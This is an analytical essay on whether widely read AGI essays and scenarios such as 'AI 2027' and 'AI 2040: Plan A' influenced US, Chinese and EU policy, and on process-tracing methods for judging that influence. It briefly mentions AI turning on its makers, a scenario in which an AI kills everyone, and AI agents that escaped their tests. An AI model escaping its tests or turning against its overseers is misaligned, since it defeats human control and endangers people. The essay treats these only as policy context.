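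Scholars disagree about whether the two countries are in a race for AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says they are not, though it warns that rhetoric is moving in that direction. The University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and RAND commissioned papers on the subject, and the summary of the collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), says the race will probably intensify. In one of the papers, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable. The expectation of a race may be wrong, but it was common among people who were not promoting an essay.

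Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Aschenbrenner urged the US to stay ahead of China, so he was trying to change events as well as describe them. *AI 2027*, by contrast, describes a race in which the Americans stay ahead of China and their own AI kills everyone. *Against racing to AGI* correctly says that *AI 2027* predicts a race without endorsing it.

Readers could still take the opposite lesson from the story, especially if they were busy and came away thinking mainly about China. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a critical essay, stresses the characters' belief that they must build more capable AI or "catastrophically lose to China". That belief is in the story to show how frightened people make a fatal mistake. Vance, too, responded to the idea of a pause by asking whether China would keep going.

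Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" does argue that America must beat China, so readers who finish it convinced of that have understood it. Critics who treat the two texts as a single cause blame Kokotajlo's team for a policy it warned against.

Even people who reject the race framing may support policies that go with it. Douthat put to Chan the hawks' argument that if superintelligence is two to six years away, even a few months' lead over an authoritarian government could matter a great deal. Chan replied that the risk of Chinese AGI was overblown, but he wanted to keep the existing chip controls because people may have underestimated the danger of AI-assisted hacking. He had also given lawmakers the skeptical view, saying in written testimony to the House Select Committee in April 2026 that China was taking a different approach to AI.

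### Testing for a self-fulfilling prophecy

The second claim requires a chain of events that runs from an American text to Beijing and back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that US-associated actors have almost entirely constructed the story of China's race to superintelligence. It warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. This is plausible, and each step would leave its own evidence.

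| Step | Evidence that would show it | What was public by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A text makes US policy more aggressive | A draft or memo that uses the text's argument to justify the change | No known example |
| Chinese leaders see a bid for dominance | Party or government papers that cite the text, or a policy it caused | A Chinese complaint about Trump's AI strategy, but not about an essay |
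| China starts to race | An AGI deadline, a large new budget, chips moved to state sites | A cautious line in the five-year plan |
| The US responds to China's change | Officials who cite the new Chinese program as a reason to speed up | Claims of a Chinese race since 2017, well before any such change |

The Chinese complaint was reported by Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who was at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 when Trump's strategy came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant pointed to the strategy's opening line, which says that the US is in a race for global dominance in AI. The participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety measures. This is a single remark at a meeting, but it shows how American talk of a race could weaken the case for safety in China. The remark was about an official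 strategy, which Chinese leaders have much more reason to study than a blog post by a former OpenAI employee.

Very little is public about how Chinese analysts read "Situational Awareness" or "AI 2027". The nearest evidence is about American companies. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion of the 2026 Shanghai conference, lists the companies' repeated warnings about China among the tensions that made the conference so important to Beijing. China used the conference to propose a different model of AI development. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) describes Xi promising to challenge American dominance through open-source models and warning of "new historical injustices" from unequal access to AI. Xi was competing with the US, but for influence in countries that can't afford American models.

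If China started a crash program in 2027, the program would have at least three possible causes older than Aschenbrenner's essay. Chan says Chinese officials and companies feared falling behind when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world champion at the board game Go, and again when ChatGPT appeared. The chip controls gave them another reason to worry in 2022. The best proof of a self-fulfilling prophecy would be a record showing that Chinese leaders rejected an AGI program, then approved one because they had read about an American plan to win the race. Such records would probably stay secret for decades.

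Researchers could get weaker evidence sooner by counting how often Chinese policy journals described AGI as a source of permanent dominance before and after June 2024, and noting which American sources they cited. If those descriptions became more common but the journals cited chip controls and new models rather than the essays, the essays would look less important.

### Whether race talk crowds out cooperation

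The third claim has better evidence, at least for race talk in general. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event in the Capitol with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent posted that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Mallaby says he has listened to Trump administration officials explain at length why the US must stay ahead of China, and that they had "zero to say" about AI spreading to criminals and terrorists.

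Mallaby thinks this neglects the more urgent problem of dangerous AI reaching criminals. In June 2026 he put the best Chinese models about eight months behind the American ones. Chinese companies usually release their models for anyone to download, so at some point they would release one that could hack as well as Claude Mythos Preview, and every criminal group could use it without safeguards. He would ease the chip controls slightly if China agreed to help limit the spread of dangerous AI. He compares this to the Cold War, when the US and the Soviet Union were enemies but still agreed in 1968 on a treaty to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

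Some barriers to cooperation are government decisions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the international network of government AI safety institutes excluded Chinese institutions, and that the US put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. They think China is eager to cooperate on risks. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) reports that Xi told scientists on July 8 that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", a darker tone than he had used before. But his interest in AI safety doesn't mean he would accept foreign inspectors in Chinese data centers.

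Rivalry has not made talks impossible. The same week that Transformer described the attacks on Sanders, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering official AI talks. Bessent was to lead the US side, despite what he had posted. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* links those talks to a visit by Xi planned for September 24. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, also thought AI governance could come up before the summit. Biden's officials had likewise talked with China about safety while restricting its access to chips. Race talk seems to make cooperation politically risky, but leaders can accept that risk if they want an agreement.

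The essays' share of the blame is much harder to establish. Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause in a few words and thought a safety treaty was fanciful, so an official who agreed with him would have less reason to negotiate. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy", an idea that Transformer reports he credited to a RAND draft. Democracies would use their lead in AI to offer other countries a share of its benefits as an alternative to facing a superior military. Chinese leaders would probably find that offer threatening. But the officials who criticized Sanders did not need either essay to distrust China.

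### "AI 2040: Plan A"

The team behind "AI 2027" has since written "AI 2040: Plan A", which describes in detail the kind of cooperation that race talk supposedly prevents, an agreement between the US and China to delay superintelligence. Kokotajlo explained the scenario to Lawfare in August 2026. In it, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates debate five plans. The team doesn't say who wins.

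Under Plan D, the US goes as fast as it can. Under Plan C, it slows down for safety by only a few months, because its lead over China is only about six months. Plan B gains more time by holding China back, with methods from strict export controls to cyberattacks and even missile strikes. Plan A is a deal with China to proceed slowly and openly, and Plan S shuts everything down.

Kokotajlo described Plan A's four principles in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments would buy time by preventing AI from rapidly improving itself. Companies would publish their research. AI would spread widely, so that no company or country had a monopoly. Governments would need to be able to undo the growth in computing power if the deal collapsed.

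The second principle also makes the deal enforceable, because neither country would have to take the other's word. All new AI chips would go to declared data centers. Some of these centers would only serve customers, and slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training new models. Conversations with chatbots there would stay as private as they are now. Research and training would happen in separate centers, where inspectors from several countries would make sure the operators recorded and published everything. Outside scientists could then spot dangerous methods without relying on a regulator that might lack expertise or give in to pressure.

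Rodriguez and Cox report the team's estimate that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. The team thinks a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones.

The fourth principle addresses a danger that the delay creates. Computing power would keep growing during the agreement, so if the deal broke down, the race would restart at a much higher speed. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times more computing power makes AI research about three times faster, so a hundred times more would make it about ten times faster. At that speed, getting from automated AI research to superintelligence would take about five weeks if it would otherwise have taken a year. Plan A would therefore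 make the new data centers easy to destroy. If the deal failed, governments would wreck them and return to roughly the computing power they had at the start. The team calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Kokotajlo considers it a fail-safe and thinks the plan could work without it, but at greater risk.

In the scenario, development pauses in the mid-2030s, when AI already outperforms top human experts, and researchers use it to work on controlling later systems. Only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the rest live comfortably on a dividend from AI's profits. If researchers still don't know how to control superintelligence by 2040, the pause can continue.

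A similar proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also relies on a coalition led by the US and China. It would limit how much computing anyone could use to train a model and restrict dangerous research, while keeping today's safe uses available. Plan A lets more research continue but makes it public. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal.

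Friedman doubts that both governments would accept Plan A. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the plan would attract China by offering it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the US kept a decisive lead instead, Beijing would see the deal as containment. Even if each country could verify that the other was following the rules, they would still have to agree on who should be ahead.

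Kokotajlo's best answer is that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, threatens the country that owns it. He thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on their makers under current conditions. An American president who believed that would see much less value in keeping the lead. Kokotajlo also points out that the US and the Soviet Union planned World War II strategy together even while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project. But both countries could see the enemy they shared, and leaders who doubt the danger from AI see no such enemy.

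He has already changed his mind about one part of the plan. In the scenario, Congress does little that matters until the US reaches a deal with China. He told Lawfare that he might regret this, because a deal would be easier to get if the US had already begun regulating its own companies. He also argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. This answers Vance's question about a pause more directly than anything in "AI 2027", but it is only partly reassuring, since Chinese companies could still close the gap.

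The team puts the chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if they do. When the plan came out, he told Axios that it was worth recommending the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

No serving official is publicly known to have read "AI 2040", though some have probably heard its argument from the team directly.

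## How much policy change can be attributed to the texts

When an official reads an essay and later does what its author wanted, the essay may have changed the decision, or the official may have been about to make the same decision anyway. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the essay, so they usually rely on process tracing, which means looking for evidence that each explanation would have left behind, such as drafts, dates, wording and memories.

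### Four tests

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) explains the four standard tests with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse has disappeared and its trainer is dead from a blow to the head. The suspects serve as hypotheses and the clues as tests. The tests differ in whether a hypothesis must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to establish it.

Straw-in-the-wind evidence only makes a hypothesis slightly more or less likely. The dog at the stable did nothing on the night the horse vanished, so the visitor was probably someone it knew, perhaps Straker himself, but that alone doesn't prove his guilt. A hoop test can eliminate a hypothesis but can't prove it. Someone drugged the stable boy with opium in his curried mutton, and only a member of Straker's household could have put it there, which rules out Simpson, an outsider. The drugged curry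 is also smoking-gun evidence for another hypothesis, that the plot began in Straker's household. Smoking-gun evidence is enough to establish a hypothesis, but a hypothesis can be true without it.

A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others. Single clues that strong are rare in social science. In "Silver Blaze," Sherlock Holmes has to combine several clues. He rules out Simpson as the killer, then rules out suicide because Straker could not have struck himself so hard. The remaining clues point to the horse, which kicked Straker when he tried to injure it.

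The same tests apply to an essay suspected of causing a ban on chip sales.

| Test | Evidence to look for | If it turns up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The official uses a common phrase that is also in the essay | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely |
| Hoop | The essay was available before officials settled on the ban | Still possible | Ruled out |
| Smoking gun | An early draft copies the essay's wording and its reason | Close to established | Somewhat less likely |
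| Doubly decisive | A complete file of drafts and notes gives the essay as the only reason | Established, and rivals ruled out | Ruled out |

In Washington, the most useful hoop test has been whether a text was published before the policy change it might explain. "Situational Awareness" came too late to have caused the October 2022 chip controls, as did Coxon's thread to have started the Senate's AI safety bill and "AI 2027" to have turned Vance against heavy regulation. But an argument can reach officials before it is published, since both Amodei and the "AI 2027" team sought comments on their drafts. An author may therefore have influenced a policy that came before the published text.

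Closely matching wording would be strong evidence that an essay influenced a policy. Such a match revealed that an OpenAI post was the source of Representative Zach Nunn's remark about Zhipu. No known government decision matches an essay that closely. This is only weak evidence against the essays' influence, because copied sentences would be easiest to find in drafts, which the public rarely sees.

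Collier warns that a clue's strength depends on what the investigator already knows. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze," the horse trainer Straker carried a surgical knife. If a trainer would never carry such a knife, it proves that Straker meant to hurt the horse, but if carrying one is only unusual, it could be a coincidence.

The name, leadership and membership of President Trump's newest AI task force are also weak evidence that the essays influenced policy. In October 2026 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The administration had already begun to call ordinary AI "super intelligence". Vance is known to have read "AI 2027", but a vice president could expect a seat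 whatever he had read. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the group's task as reconciling fiercely divided factions in the Cabinet, which is reason enough to create it.

The case that an essay changed officials' minds is stronger if they also adopted its author's other recommendations, and most of these authors made more than one. The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China, as Amodei had asked, but a month later it withdrew a worldwide chip export rule much like the one he had proposed. Officials persuaded by his reasons would probably have kept both policies.

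### How far a clue should move the odds

Most evidence falls somewhere between the four tests. In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends newer work that treats the tests' strength as a matter of degree and uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Applying it requires estimating how probable the explanation was before considering the evidence, and how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true and if it were false.

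In an invented case, an essay called "The Short Road" asks for a ban on sales of the K9 chip to China, and a researcher starts with a 20 percent chance that the essay changed the decision. Pruitt, a director on the National Security Council staff, then says that she read it. The researcher thinks she would be 90 percent likely to say so if the essay had changed the decision, and 50 percent likely if it hadn't, since people read many things that make no difference.

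In 1,000 such cases, the essay would have changed the decision in 200, and the official would say she read it in 180 of those. She would also say she read it in 400 of the 800 cases where it made no difference. So 580 officials would report reading the essay, and it would have changed the decision in 180 of those cases, or about 31 percent. Pruitt's statement should therefore raise the researcher's estimate that the essay changed the decision from 20 percent to about 31 percent.

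Suppose the researcher instead finds a draft of the ban that copies the essay's wording. Such drafts seldom survive, so the chance of finding one might be only 30 percent if the essay changed the decision, and 1 percent if it made no difference. In the same 1,000 cases, the researcher would find a copied draft in 60 of the 200 where the essay changed the decision and in 8 of the 800 where it didn't. The essay therefore changed the decision in 60 of the 68 cases with a copied draft, or about 88 percent.

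A draft that copies the essay is less likely to be found than a statement, but it is much better evidence that the essay influenced the policy. Such a draft is 30 times as likely to be found if the essay had influence as if it didn't, while a statement is only 1.8 times as likely.

Missing evidence changes the estimate in the same way. If no draft turns up, the estimate falls only from 20 percent to 15. If Pruitt doesn't say that she read the essay, it falls to about 5 percent. That drop would be too large for real officials, who often don't mention what they read. Suppose only 30 percent of officials would mention an essay that changed their decision, and 15 percent would mention one that didn't. Silence would then lower the estimate only to about 17 percent, so an essay's absence from a hearing or a speech is weak evidence that it had no influence.

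The 1 percent figure is the assumption most likely to be wrong, because an aide who needs a good sentence might copy one from an essay after the department has decided. If that happened in 10 percent of the cases in which the essay made no difference, a copied draft would raise the estimate only to 43 percent. The researcher therefore needs to know whether the aide wrote the draft before or after the decision. Pruitt's statement adds almost nothing once the draft has been found, since anyone who copied the essay had seen it.

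The most promising American case for the texts' influence is the halt in H20 sales soon after Amodei asked for one. The timing doesn't make that influence more likely, though, because officials reacting to DeepSeek alone might have acted on the same schedule.

### A paper trail in Brussels

A European case is better documented. The European Commission proposes the European Union's laws and budget. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told a conference in May 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought" AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

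The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, requested the documents behind this claim. About three months later, the Commission answered that it had relied on its staff's professional knowledge and on scientific literature, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The Commission named four experts, who were Amodei, Altman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission also supplied quotations.

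The evidence therefore points to company leaders, but not clearly to their essays. Neither account identifies an essay among the sources, and executives often make such forecasts in interviews and on stage. Amodei's January 2025 essay on DeepSeek gave 2026 or 2027 as the most likely date for AI smarter than almost all humans. On February 11, von der Leyen told a summit in Paris that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). The essay came before the speech, but "approach human reasoning" is a weaker claim than Amodei's, and any of the four could have been the source. By May, the Commission had changed "some expect" to "we expect", presenting as its own a forecast it had earlier attributed to others.

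In November more than 70 scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The number of signatures later passed 200. In their letter, the scientists dismiss the executives' forecasts as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The text posted by a Czech blog, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), names the three executives but leaves out Bengio, the one academic on the Commission's list. This omission makes the Commission look more dependent on industry than its answer suggests.

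The answer is also weaker evidence than a file from before the speech would be, because officials who have to defend a sentence will look for respectable names, whether or not those people inspired it. The Irish Council found that at least one link in the answer came from ChatGPT and complained to the European Ombudsman, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. If staff used a chatbot to find support after the speech, some of the listed sources may have played no part in it. The Commission's statement that people always oversee its use of AI doesn't show when someone found the link, whereas a dated draft with the speechwriter's notes would.

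Even if von der Leyen's AI claim could be traced conclusively to Amodei, that would explain only a few of her sentences. She was arguing for a more flexible budget, because the EU commits 90 percent of the current one in advance. She also cited floods, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and her argument would be just as strong without AI. A spokesperson later told RTÉ that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested.

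Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argue that the executives' claims have also entered policy. They quote the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The phrase is weak evidence of the executives' influence, since it was in general use by 2025. They also object to the EU's goal of tripling data center capacity within five to seven years, but a government could want more data centers just to keep up economically. Kris Shrishak works for the Irish Council and signed the letter, so he is one of the critics whose case depends on the executives having influence. Still, his organization's request produced a list of names, and the American cases have nothing comparable. Researchers could request records from the Commerce Department under the Freedom of Information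 Act, although agencies can withhold drafts and internal advice.

### The cases compared

The table gives the highest of the five levels, from circulation to changed decision, that public evidence supports in each case.

| Case | Highest level shown | Best evidence | Main rival cause | Did policy move as the text asked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | None possible | The texts came later | Research from 2020 whose authors joined the White House | Yes, but before the texts existed |
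| "Situational Awareness" and Biden's AI memorandum, October 2024 | None | It offered companies help against theft four months after the essay | Officials' own work on AI since 2021 | Partly |
| "Situational Awareness" and the Trump administration | Circulation, from unnamed sources | Fortune's report | Company leaders' access; new models | Mostly not |
| US-China commission's AGI proposal | None | A commissioner says he put it forward | His experience in the Senate | No; Congress did not create the program |
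| "AI 2027" and Sullivan | Readership, after he left office | His own account | Contact with company leaders | The text made no request |
| "AI 2027" and Vance | Readership | His own remark | Views on China that he already held | The text made no request |
| "AI 2027" team and Lummis's bill | None for the text | Kokotajlo says they advised her office | Direct advice from the team | Partly; she introduced a bill |
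| "Situational Awareness" in Congress | Citation by a witness | Mahmood's testimony, April 2026 | Newer cases of theft | No known security mandate |
| Amodei's essays in Congress | Citation by witnesses | "A country of geniuses in a data center" | Clark's testimony and Anthropic's experiments | No |
| Amodei and the H20 halt, April 2025 | None | He had asked for it | DeepSeek's success | Yes, for three months |
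| Amodei and Pottinger, and the remote-access rule, November 2026 | None | Similar content | The Megaspeed affair; a House bill | Largely |
| Briefing papers for the Capitol forum | Citation | One sentence on "Situational Awareness" | Four other proposals on the same list | No |
| Survey of national security practitioners, 2026 | None | Median date of 2032 for AGI | New models | Not applicable |
| Coxon's thread | Readership, probably; unnamed sources report more | Lawmakers' reactions within 48 hours | AI agents that escaped their tests | No law; companies made some moves |
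| "AI 2040" | None among serving officials | The team's talks with policymakers | Not applicable | No |
| Von der Leyen's forecast | Citation of company leaders, not clearly of essays | The Commission's answer | Bengio; staff knowledge | No request about the budget |

No case includes evidence that a text changed a policy decision, and the only reports of one changing someone's mind are secondhand and concern Coxon's thread. The evidence that officials read a text and the evidence of policy change come from different cases. Vance and Sullivan certainly read "AI 2027", but it contained no policy recommendations to compare with what the government did. For a while, the government's chip policy matched what Amodei asked for, but nobody who made those decisions is known to have read his essays.

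If Washington adopts the delay and open research that the AI Futures Project now proposes in the sequel, researchers will have a much better chance of telling where the policy came from than they have with export controls, which many people had proposed for many reasons.

The H20 halt is the existing case that most deserves a closer look. A Commerce Department draft from before January 2025 that already banned the chip would show that neither DeepSeek nor Amodei's essay prompted the ban. Notes from February that repeat his argument about millions of chips would give good reason to suspect that the essay influenced the decision. For Lummis's bill, the first email between her office and Kokotajlo's team might show whether the scenario got the team its meeting.

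Rival explanations don't always exclude each other. DeepSeek's success and Amodei's essay, for example, could both have influenced the same official. Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that researchers have to allow for such overlaps. Evidence that DeepSeek alarmed Washington makes it less likely that the essay was needed to stop the sales, because the alarm might have been enough, but it doesn't show that the essay had no effect. An essay could also have brought a decision forward by a few weeks, or added a product to a list, without being the reason for the decision.

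Ruling out every other known influence doesn't show that an essay caused a policy change, because an outsider never has a complete list of what might have influenced an official. The list may be missing a classified briefing, a donor or a conversation at dinner.

### What distorts the evidence

Officials and authors often rely on the same sources. *AI 2027* begins by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Someone who heard those forecasts directly, as Sullivan and Buchanan did, could come to share the scenario's expectations without reading it, so agreement about dates is poor evidence that an official read it. Unusual details are better evidence because they are less likely to have come from elsewhere. An official's claim that China had 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI, or use of the term "superhuman coders",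 would be stronger evidence than a mention of "2027".

A similar problem arises when officials already held the view, as Vance and some of Biden's advisers did. Von der Leyen is unusual because she volunteered both an earlier and a later forecast, 2050 and 2026. But she cited no document for the earlier date, and by her account the EU designed the current budget in 2019 and 2020. Anyone's forecast could have changed over those five years, which included the release of ChatGPT. An essay may also make officials surer of what they already think. This could matter a great deal in a close argument inside the government, but it would leave almost no evidence because the officials would say the same things before and after.

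Reporters often have good reasons to withhold sources' names, but doing so makes it hard to tell how many independent pieces of evidence there are. If five officials independently gave evidence as strong as Pruitt's statement, together they would raise a 20 percent estimate to about 83 percent. Five articles that all rely on the same aide should raise it only to 31 percent. This problem affects both Fortune's claim that "Situational Awareness" circulated among national security officials and Semafor's report that Coxon had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. Repetition can also make a claim stronger than its source, as happened with the Semafor report.

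Authors and their admirers tend to count a famous reader as a success. When Vance mentioned the paper, the writer Patrick McKenzie called it "another win for the essay meta", in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. McKenzie reasoned, sensibly, that senior politicians and their staff will read something, so a careful author may as well try to supply it instead of leaving it to an average explainer or a cable news guest. But he was celebrating readership rather than a change in policy, and Vance's next answer was about China. Authors' statements are more useful as evidence when they go against the author's interest, as Amodei's admissions of failure do.

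People study the texts that spread, and this is the hardest distortion to correct. Mowshowitz tells writers that they would be surprised who might read their essays, and names Ivanka Trump and Vance as examples, but nobody lists the essays that no official opened. If only 2 percent of comparable essays change a decision, the starting estimate of 20 percent for "The Short Road" was far too high. Pruitt's statement would then raise the estimate only to about 3.5 percent, and even the copied draft would raise it only to 38 percent. A famous essay may deserve a higher starting estimate than an obscure one, but fame shows that a text circulated, which doesn't mean it changed a decision.

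Researchers can partly avoid this problem by starting with a decision and working backward. Collier suggests beginning with a narrative or timeline before choosing the tests. WIRED's reporters worked back from the October 2022 controls to the Georgetown papers of 2020. The case that these papers shaped American AI policy is stronger than the case for any of the famous essays, but someone starting with the most widely read texts about AGI would probably have missed them.
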